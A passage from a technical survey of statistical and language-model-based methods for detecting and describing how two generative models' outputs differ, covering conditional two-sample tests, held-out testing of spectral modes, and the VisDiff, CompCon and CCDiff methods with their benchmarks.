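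They simulated two sources with ten covariates in place of a prompt embedding and outputs that differed by a constant. The ratio r was bounded in one setting and unbounded in the other, where a few observations could therefore receive very large weights. The table shows how often two tests found the difference at the 5% level, by sample size. The conditional MMD test here estimates the responses by averaging over nearby covariates and needs no weights.

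| Test | Ratio | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted MMD | Bounded | 27% | 64% | 91% | 100% |
| Weighted MMD | Unbounded | 12% | 14% | 10% | 9% |
| Conditional MMD | Bounded | 43% | 81% | 99% | 100% |
| Conditional MMD | Unbounded | 11% | 21% | 34% | 49% |

With an unbounded ratio, the weighted test has essentially no power, because it also rejects in 7–13% of cases when there is no difference. Estimating the ratio is harder still in high dimensions, and prompt embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions. On a superconductor dataset with 81 features, several of the weighted tests gave too many false alarms when a linear model estimated the ratio. A more flexible model reduced the problem considerably.

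Lee and colleagues also show how to use any conditional independence test to check whether an output still depends on its source once the prompt is known. These tests require their own assumptions. One such test, the generalized covariance measure, was less affected by the unbounded ratio and reached 70% power with 2,000 samples.

### Finding the prompts on which the models differ

The tests so far can show that two models differ on some prompts but do not identify them. Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, give an answer for each prompt separately. They estimate each model's conditional mean embedding by ridge regression and calculate a radius B(t) around each estimate. The test rejects at prompt t if

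‖μ̂_P(t) − μ̂_Q(t)‖ > B_P(t) + B_Q(t),

that is, if the two confidence regions do not overlap.

For each model, with probability at least 1 − α/2, the true embedding lies within the radius of its estimate at all prompts simultaneously. When this holds for both models and their true embeddings at t are equal, the estimates are at most B_P(t) + B_Q(t) apart by the triangle inequality. The probability of any false rejection across all possible prompts is therefore at most α, so the test needs no correction for the number of prompts.

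Each radius is a product βσ(t). The factor σ(t) depends on how close the observed prompts are:

σ(t)² = k_T(t, t) − k_tᵀ(K_T + λI)⁻¹k_t.

Suppose a model has answered a single prompt, "nurse", once, and λ = 0.05. Then σ is 0.22 at "nurse", 0.48 at a prompt whose kernel value with "nurse" is 0.9, and 1 at an unrelated prompt. The regions are widest where data are lacking, so the test rarely rejects there.

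The factor β includes an allowance for random variation in the outputs and a limit S on how sharply the average response can change with the prompt. The test avoids the hardness result by assuming that such a limit is known, an assumption that abrupt refusals can violate. The guarantee does not require independent data, so one can choose new prompts based on earlier outputs. One version of the bound also holds for all sample sizes at once, which allows one to repeat the test as data arrive.

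Nobody knows S in practice, and the theoretical regions are very wide. Massiani and colleagues therefore choose β from the data. They repeatedly resample each model's data with replacement, split off two artificial datasets, and find how large β must be to avoid rejections between the two. This makes the regions much narrower, but the proof of the error guarantee does not cover a β chosen this way.

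The experiments used simulated functions, mostly with 100 observations per source. The resampled version kept the false alarm rate at the intended level, and its power was similar to that of an existing global test, even though the existing test was given the true noise distribution. When the two sources differed only in a region that the data rarely covered, the local test detected the difference more often than the global test, because the global test averages the difference with many observations from regions where the sources don't differ.

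Another experiment compared output kernels on two sources with the same average output but differently shaped noise. A Gaussian kernel detected the difference, while a linear kernel, which compares only averages, rejected no more often than chance. When only the averages differed, Gaussian kernels had less power than simpler ones. In a third experiment, which monitored a changing system, changes had to be larger to be detected when the inputs had more dimensions, so the method may need far more data with prompt embeddings than in these simulations.

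### Testing a mode that a spectral method has found

PromptSplit and the other spectral methods find the directions in which two samples differ most. Testing such a direction on the same samples, as if the investigator had chosen it in advance, gives far too many false positives.

Suppose that two copies of one model each generate 1,000 images, spread evenly over 100 kinds. By chance, the kind with the largest excess in the first sample will typically have about 11 more images in that sample than in the second. A one-sided test at the 5% level on that kind alone would give a false positive about 99% of the time. On a fresh sample, the same test would give one only 5% of the time, because the kind was chosen without using the data it is tested on.

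A held-out test of a PromptSplit mode works as follows:

1. Run the spectral method on one set of prompts and outputs, and fix the eigenvector v, scaled to length 1, along with the kernels, bandwidths and η.
2. Collect new prompts from the same source and one new output from each model per prompt.
3. Compute dᵢ = s(tᵢ, xᵢ)² − η·s(tᵢ, yᵢ)² for each prompt, where s is the score of a prompt-output pair along v.
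4. Test whether the average of the dᵢ is greater than zero, for example with a one-sided t-test.

The average of the dᵢ is an unbiased estimate of the excess along v. It will usually be smaller than the original eigenvalue, which is too large on average because the search tends to select directions in which chance enlarged the difference. For a mode that makes up 5% of the test model's pairs and 3% of the reference model's, a test with η = 1 needs about 1,200 new prompts for 80% power at the 5% level. Testing five modes with a Bonferroni correction raises this to about 1,900.

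A test on new outputs for the original prompts is also valid, but its result applies only to those prompts. If new outputs are unavailable, one can split the data before the search, at the risk of missing rare modes in the smaller discovery sample.

There is one valid way to use the same data for both the search and the test. With shared prompts and η = 1, one can swap the two models' outputs on randomly chosen prompts, repeat the entire spectral search after each round of swaps, and compare the original largest eigenvalue with those from the swapped data. This accounts for the search, but a rejection shows only that the models differ somehow. It does not confirm the leading mode, let alone the second or third. At the speed that Lotfian and colleagues report for 30,000 pairs per model and r = 3,000, 999 repetitions would take more than two days.

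### What each design needs

None of these tests can show that two models respond alike, because a difference may be too small or too rare to detect with the sample. The table lists what each design requires and what a rejection means.

| Design | Shared prompts | Overlap | Repeated outputs | Smoothness | Conclusion from a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few fixed prompts, many outputs | Yes | Automatic | Yes, about ten per prompt in the API audit | Not needed | The models differ on at least one of these prompts |
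| Many shared prompts, one output per model | Yes | Automatic | No | Only for power | The models differ on some prompts from this source |
| Different prompts, weighted test | No | Yes, without extreme weights | No | The ratio of prompt frequencies must be easy to estimate | The models differ on some prompts that both receive |
| Different prompts, local test | No | Near any prompt where it is to find a difference | No | Both models' average responses must change gradually, within a known limit | The models differ on the prompts that the test marks |

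## From an eigenvector to a described difference

A spectral method scores every prompt-output pair but does not describe the difference between the models. A person or a language model has to read the highest-scoring pairs and say what they share. That description is a new claim, and it can be wrong even when the eigenvector reflects a real difference.

PromptSplit (Lotfian et al.), for example, compares Qwen 3 with Gemma 3 and describes one leading mode as questions about actors. It shows four such questions, including who voiced Gaston in *Beauty and the Beast*. Qwen answered "Morgan Freeman" to all four, while Gemma gave four different names. This difference could be described as a disagreement about actors, or as a tendency of Qwen to answer "Morgan Freeman" when it lacks the right answer. Only the second description predicts that the name will also be common in Qwen's answers to new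 questions about actors.

### What a description claims

A complete description names an attribute of the outputs and a kind of prompt. Let a(x) be 1 if output x has the attribute and 0 if not, and let D be the set of prompts of that kind. With X and Y for the test and reference models' outputs for prompt T, the claim is

E[a(X) − a(Y) | T in D] > 0.

If the description also implies that this kind of prompt matters, the difference should be smaller for other prompts. The held-out test of a mode confirms the eigenvector, not the words, so the description needs its own check:

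1. Fix the description.
2. Collect new prompts that fit it but do not mention the attribute, and other prompts that do not fit it.
3. Generate one output from each model for every prompt.
4. Label each output for the attribute without knowing which model produced it.
5. Compare the two models' frequencies on each set of prompts.

Suppose the description is that the test model shows more women for prompts about hospitals. On 200 new hospital prompts, the test model alone shows a woman in 40 cases and the reference model alone in 20, a difference of 10 percentage points. If the models were equally likely to show a woman, 60 disagreements would split at least 40 to 20 in the test model's favour less than 1% of the time. On 200 other prompts the counts are 22 and 18, a difference of 2 points. The two differences are 8 points apart, with a standard error of about 5, so the data support a difference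 on hospital prompts but do not yet show that it is specific to them.

Labelling errors also affect the measured difference. If the labeller recognises 90% of the women and mistakes 10% of the men for women in both models' outputs, the measured difference in the share of women is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the true one. Errors that are equally common for both models therefore only shrink the difference, but errors that depend on a model's style can produce a difference where none exists.

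*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) reports two numbers for each description of how two language models differ. Frequency f is the share of new prompts on which a judge model sees the behaviour more strongly in one of the two responses. Accuracy is the share of those cases in which the description names the right model. The difference between the models is f·(2·accuracy − 1). In the hospital example, f is 30% and accuracy is 67%, which gives 10 points again.

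The descriptions were tested on 500 new prompts. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%, or 17 prompts. For another fine-tuned model, a description about factual errors had an accuracy of 72.0%, a frequency of 26.5% and a difference of 11.7 points. Ranking by difference alone would put the description of harmful advice well below the one about factual errors.

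### Why the top samples can mislead

A small set of images almost always has something in common. Suppose a reader might notice any of 200 unrelated attributes, each present in 20% of all outputs. The chance that at least one of them appears in six or more of ten random images is about 72%.

Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can also name a difference that does not exist. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, shuffled pairs of image sets until the two sets in each pair no longer differed. A model that named a difference in one step, from 100 images per set, still gave the original difference in 35% of cases. The original groups remained visible as clusters within the shuffled sets, and the model described them as a difference between the sets. This error nearly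 disappeared when a second stage scored the proposed descriptions on all the images.

The top-scoring samples may also be unrepresentative of the mode. Similar questions with the same answer have high joint kernel values, so they tend to score highest. The four "Morgan Freeman" answers could therefore top the list even if Qwen gives that answer to only a minority of questions about actors. Each pair contributes to the eigenvalue through its squared score, so drawing test pairs with probability proportional to their squared scores represents the mode better than taking the top ten. Drawing reference pairs the same way shows what the reference model produces along the same direction.

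Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, take a similar precaution when labelling the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a small number of active features out of many thousands. For each feature, they show a language model ten random phrases that activate it and ten that do not, instead of the ten strongest examples.

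An attribute shared by all the top samples may not be what the embedding model responded to. If the top images for "nurse" all show women in blue scrubs, a reader may describe the difference as women when the score depends on the scrubs. Scoring images of men in scrubs and of women in other clothes would show which attribute affects the score. In a test by Jiang and colleagues, the known difference was an organised tone, but one of the leading features was labelled "Q/A transition points in educational content".

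Methods can also describe the same difference at several levels. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. With one method, they found that the newer version used more tables. With another, based on sparse autoencoders, they found that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in Markdown. A direct count confirmed the increase in tables, from 0.7% to 13.9% of responses.

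### VisDiff: propose, then rank

One can also search for descriptions directly, without interpreting an eigenvector. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this for two sets of images with a method called VisDiff. A captioning model describes 20 random images from each set, and GPT-4 proposes differences between the two lists of captions. After several rounds, CLIP measures how well each description matches every image in both sets. VisDiff ranks descriptions by the probability that a random image from the first set matches better than a random image from the second.

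VisDiff's ranking of descriptions is closely related to the kernel methods. If the embedding vectors have length 1, the difference in average CLIP similarity is ⟨e, m_P − m_Q⟩, where e is the embedding of the description and m_P and m_Q are the average image embeddings. The directions VisDiff tests therefore already have descriptions, unlike those found by a spectral method, which still have to be described.

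VisDiff also discards descriptions whose scores do not differ significantly between the sets at the 5% level. With many candidates, some would pass this test by chance, so those that pass need to be checked on new images.

To measure accuracy, Dunlap and colleagues built VisDiffBench, which has 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. Of these, 37 differ mostly in style, and the other 150 are divided into three levels of difficulty. A hard pair might show salmon sushi in one set and tuna sushi in the other. GPT-4 scores each proposed description 1 if it matches the known difference, 0.5 if it partially matches and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average score of the top-ranked description for three ways of proposing differences, all using CLIP to rank the descriptions.

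| Source of the proposals | Style | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, read by GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Images, viewed by GPT-4V | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Difference of mean embeddings, decoded by BLIP-2 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The method in the last row comes closest to turning a spectral result directly into words. It works fairly well for style: subtracting photographs from clip art leaves "clip art". But subtracting dogs from cats leaves nothing the language model can describe. Truetsch and colleagues found the same weakness with a newer model, Qwen3-VL, on web images of traffic, where decoding the difference scored 0.33, compared with 0.73 for viewing the images. Giving a language model samples from a mode is therefore more promising than giving it the eigenvector.

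VisDiff can still describe a difference when an attribute is more common in one set but appears in both. Its score on hard pairs fell from 0.63 to 0.49 when 70% of one set and 30% of the other showed the attribute. In tests by Truetsch and colleagues, accuracy dropped rapidly only once more than about half the images in each set were unrelated to the difference. No method was reliable for very rare differences, such as the 42 ambulances among 784,444 vehicles in one driving dataset.

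Dunlap and colleagues also used VisDiff to compare two versions of Stable Diffusion. Its proposed differences were that version 2 produces more vivid colours and more images with frames or borders. They then tested this on a different list of prompts, where average colour saturation was 97.96 for version 2 and 93.49 for version 1. The test confirms the colour difference but does not show which prompts cause it, because VisDiff pools the images over all prompts. Pooling would also hide the swap between nurses and judges.

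### CompCon: searching for the prompts as well

CompCon adds the prompts to the description. Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, designed it to find attributes that one model produces and the other does not, along with the prompts that trigger them. It works as follows:

1. Generate three images per prompt from each model for an initial list of prompts.
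2. For each of 50 prompts, show GPT-4o the images in two rows, one per model, and ask which attributes are more common in the first row.
3. For each proposed attribute, count a prompt as diverging if the first model's images match the attribute by more than a threshold t in CLIP similarity and exceed the second model's by more than δ. Rank the attributes by their share of diverging prompts and merge near-duplicates.
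4. For each attribute, show GPT-4o samples of diverging and non-diverging prompts and ask what only the diverging ones share.
5. Ask GPT-4o for 25 new prompts that fit this description but do not mention the attribute. Generate images from both models and compute the share of these prompts that diverge.
6. Add the new prompts to the two groups and repeat steps 4 and 5. Return the description with the highest share.

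Step 5 tests each description on new prompts, but the search also uses the scores to choose the winner. If five rounds each produced a description on which the models truly diverge for 40% of prompts, the highest of the five scores would be about 51% by chance. The score also ignores prompts where the difference is reversed. If two identical models each show a woman half the time, a quarter of prompts would count as diverging, given one image per model and perfect labels. The winning description therefore needs to be tested on one more set of prompts, with differences counted in both directions.

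The supplement to *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* attributes a significant share of failures to CLIP, which sometimes labels a prompt as diverging when both images show the attribute or neither does. Since the search favours prompts that CLIP labels as diverging, it could drift towards prompts that CLIP mislabels, so the final check should use a different labeller. In a test with random attributes, the highest share of prompts labelled as diverging was 1%, compared with 15% for real attributes. This suggests that CLIP rarely labels prompts as diverging on an arbitrary attribute, but it does not rule out errors on plausible ones.

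### The benchmark of 60 differences

To test CompCon, Dunlap and colleagues built ID2, a set of 60 simulated differences. Each pairs an attribute with a kind of prompt, such as neon colours with peaceful scenes or vines with technology. All images come from one model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. For each difference, GPT-4o wrote 50 prompts of that kind, along with altered versions that mention the attribute. Images from the altered prompts stand in for the output of a model with the difference. For another 200 unrelated prompts, the paired images differ only in the random seed.

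In a check by four doctoral students, participants confirmed the attribute in all 40 annotations and the prompt description in 39. GPT-4o scored the methods' answers from 0 to 1:

| Method | Attribute, top answer | Attribute, best of five | Prompts, top answer | Prompts, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCon, five rounds | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| CompCon, one round | – | – | 0.59 | 0.72 |
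| VisDiff | 0.47 | 0.62 | – | – |
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Language model alone | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

CompCon's lead over VisDiff on attributes shrinks from 0.13 to 0.06 when each method has five attempts. VisDiff does not describe prompts, and the word-frequency method started from the attributes that CompCon had found. CompCon's attribute score drops to 0.39 when two smaller open models replace GPT-4o. According to the supplement, this version still outperforms the baselines, but VisDiff scored higher, at 0.47.

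The benchmark is probably easier than comparing real models, which differ in many ways. Apart from chance variation, each simulated pair of models differs in only one attribute, which the altered prompt explicitly requests.

### What CompCon found in PixArt and Stable Diffusion

Dunlap and colleagues compared PixArt-α with SDXL-Lightning, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. PixArt added flames to images of strong emotions, such as an enraged opera singer, and wet streets to bleak city scenes. SDXL-Lightning drew mandalas for serene, cosmic prompts. On prompts about professions, PixArt showed old men in traditional trades, while SDXL-Lightning showed women in office jobs wearing glasses. In another comparison, Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed more African American people in media professions than Playground 2.5 did.

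The search improved the descriptions. The share of new prompts that diverged rose from 8% in the first round to 52% in the last for wet streets, from 12% to 76% for mandalas and from 8% to 44% for decay. Each round had 25 prompts, so the count for wet streets rose from 2 to 13. Picking the best of several rounds could not explain a rise this large.

The wording of a description can still be wrong. CompCon described the prompts for which PixArt draws decay as contrasts between luxury and neglect, such as a banquet in a dilapidated mansion. These prompts nearly specify decay, so the difference is mainly that SDXL-Lightning fails to draw it. For another attribute, a menacing appearance, CompCon described the prompts as giving emotions to objects. Most of the new prompts also used alliteration, as in "terrified teapot", which the description left out. New prompts without alliteration would show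 whether it matters.

The results also depend on the initial prompts. A broad list of short, abstract prompts led only to abstract descriptions, while the narrower list about professions gave more specific ones.

### CCDiff: ranking concepts without a language model

*CCDiff* (Bisht, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs its main search without a language model. It collects candidate concepts from a vocabulary of the field or a small captioning model, filters them into a separate pool for each image set, and ranks them with an inverse form of canonical correlation analysis.

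Ordinary canonical correlation analysis takes two sets of variables measured on matching items and finds a weighted combination of each set, so that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible. These combinations capture what the sets have in common. CCDiff instead finds directions with low correlation and treats them as differences between the image sets. Noise can also cause low correlation, so a concept must be representative of its own image set to rank highly.

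Bisht and colleagues report that CCDiff matches or exceeds earlier methods based on language models on VisDiffBench, runs more than twice as fast and uses no language-model tokens. They also applied it to chest X-rays. Like VisDiff, CCDiff compares two sets of images and does not describe the prompts. It can also name only concepts in its pool.

### Spectral and description-based methods compared

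| | PromptSplit | VisDiff | CompCon | CCDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Scores for prompt-output pairs | Attribute | Attribute and kind of prompt | Attribute |
| Language model | Not needed, except to name modes automatically | Proposes differences | Proposes attributes, describes and writes prompts | Not needed in the main search |
| Cost, besides generating the outputs to compare | About 3.5 minutes for 30,000 pairs per model | Captions and GPT-4 calls | About $0.50, plus $0.02 and 5 minutes per attribute and round | Less than half the time of methods based on language models |
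| Can miss a difference if | The embeddings remove it | The captions omit it or CLIP cannot detect it | GPT-4o overlooks it or CLIP cannot detect it | No candidate concept names it |
| Tests with known differences | Four experiments of its own | 187 pairs of image sets | 60 simulated differences | The same 187 pairs as VisDiff |

PromptSplit searches all directions of the feature space, so it can find a difference that nobody has thought to name, but someone still has to recognise it in the samples. VisDiff and CompCon also work without a fixed list of differences, but they give their language models few examples. If an attribute appears on 1% of prompts, a batch of 50 prompts has a 39% chance of including it. PromptSplit uses every pair, although a difference this rare has only a small eigenvalue.

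No published study appears to have compared PromptSplit or a similar difference-operator method with a description-based method on the same benchmark. The closest comparisons are between language models and sparse autoencoders on text. The autoencoder method subtracts the frequency of each feature in one model's responses from its frequency in the other's, and a language model then summarises the largest differences. Jiang and colleagues found larger verified differences with this method than with language models alone, which cost two to eight times as much. *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026) presents such features as a cheaper common basis for this kind of analysis.

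Kempf and colleagues, however, used an improved language-model method and found the two methods about equal in accuracy and frequency. Only the language-model method detected that one fine-tuned model's responses averaged 68 tokens instead of 496. Neither method detected a planted difference, a model's assumption that its user is female, because it rarely affected the answers to the 1,000 ordinary prompts in the comparison.

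ID2 would allow a direct comparison of PromptSplit and CompCon on images. For each of the 60 differences, PromptSplit could analyse the 50 relevant prompts together with the 200 unrelated ones. If it detected the difference, relevant prompts would make up more of the samples drawn from the leading mode than the 20% expected by chance. The same language model could then name the attribute from these samples, and the same judge could score the answer against CompCon's.
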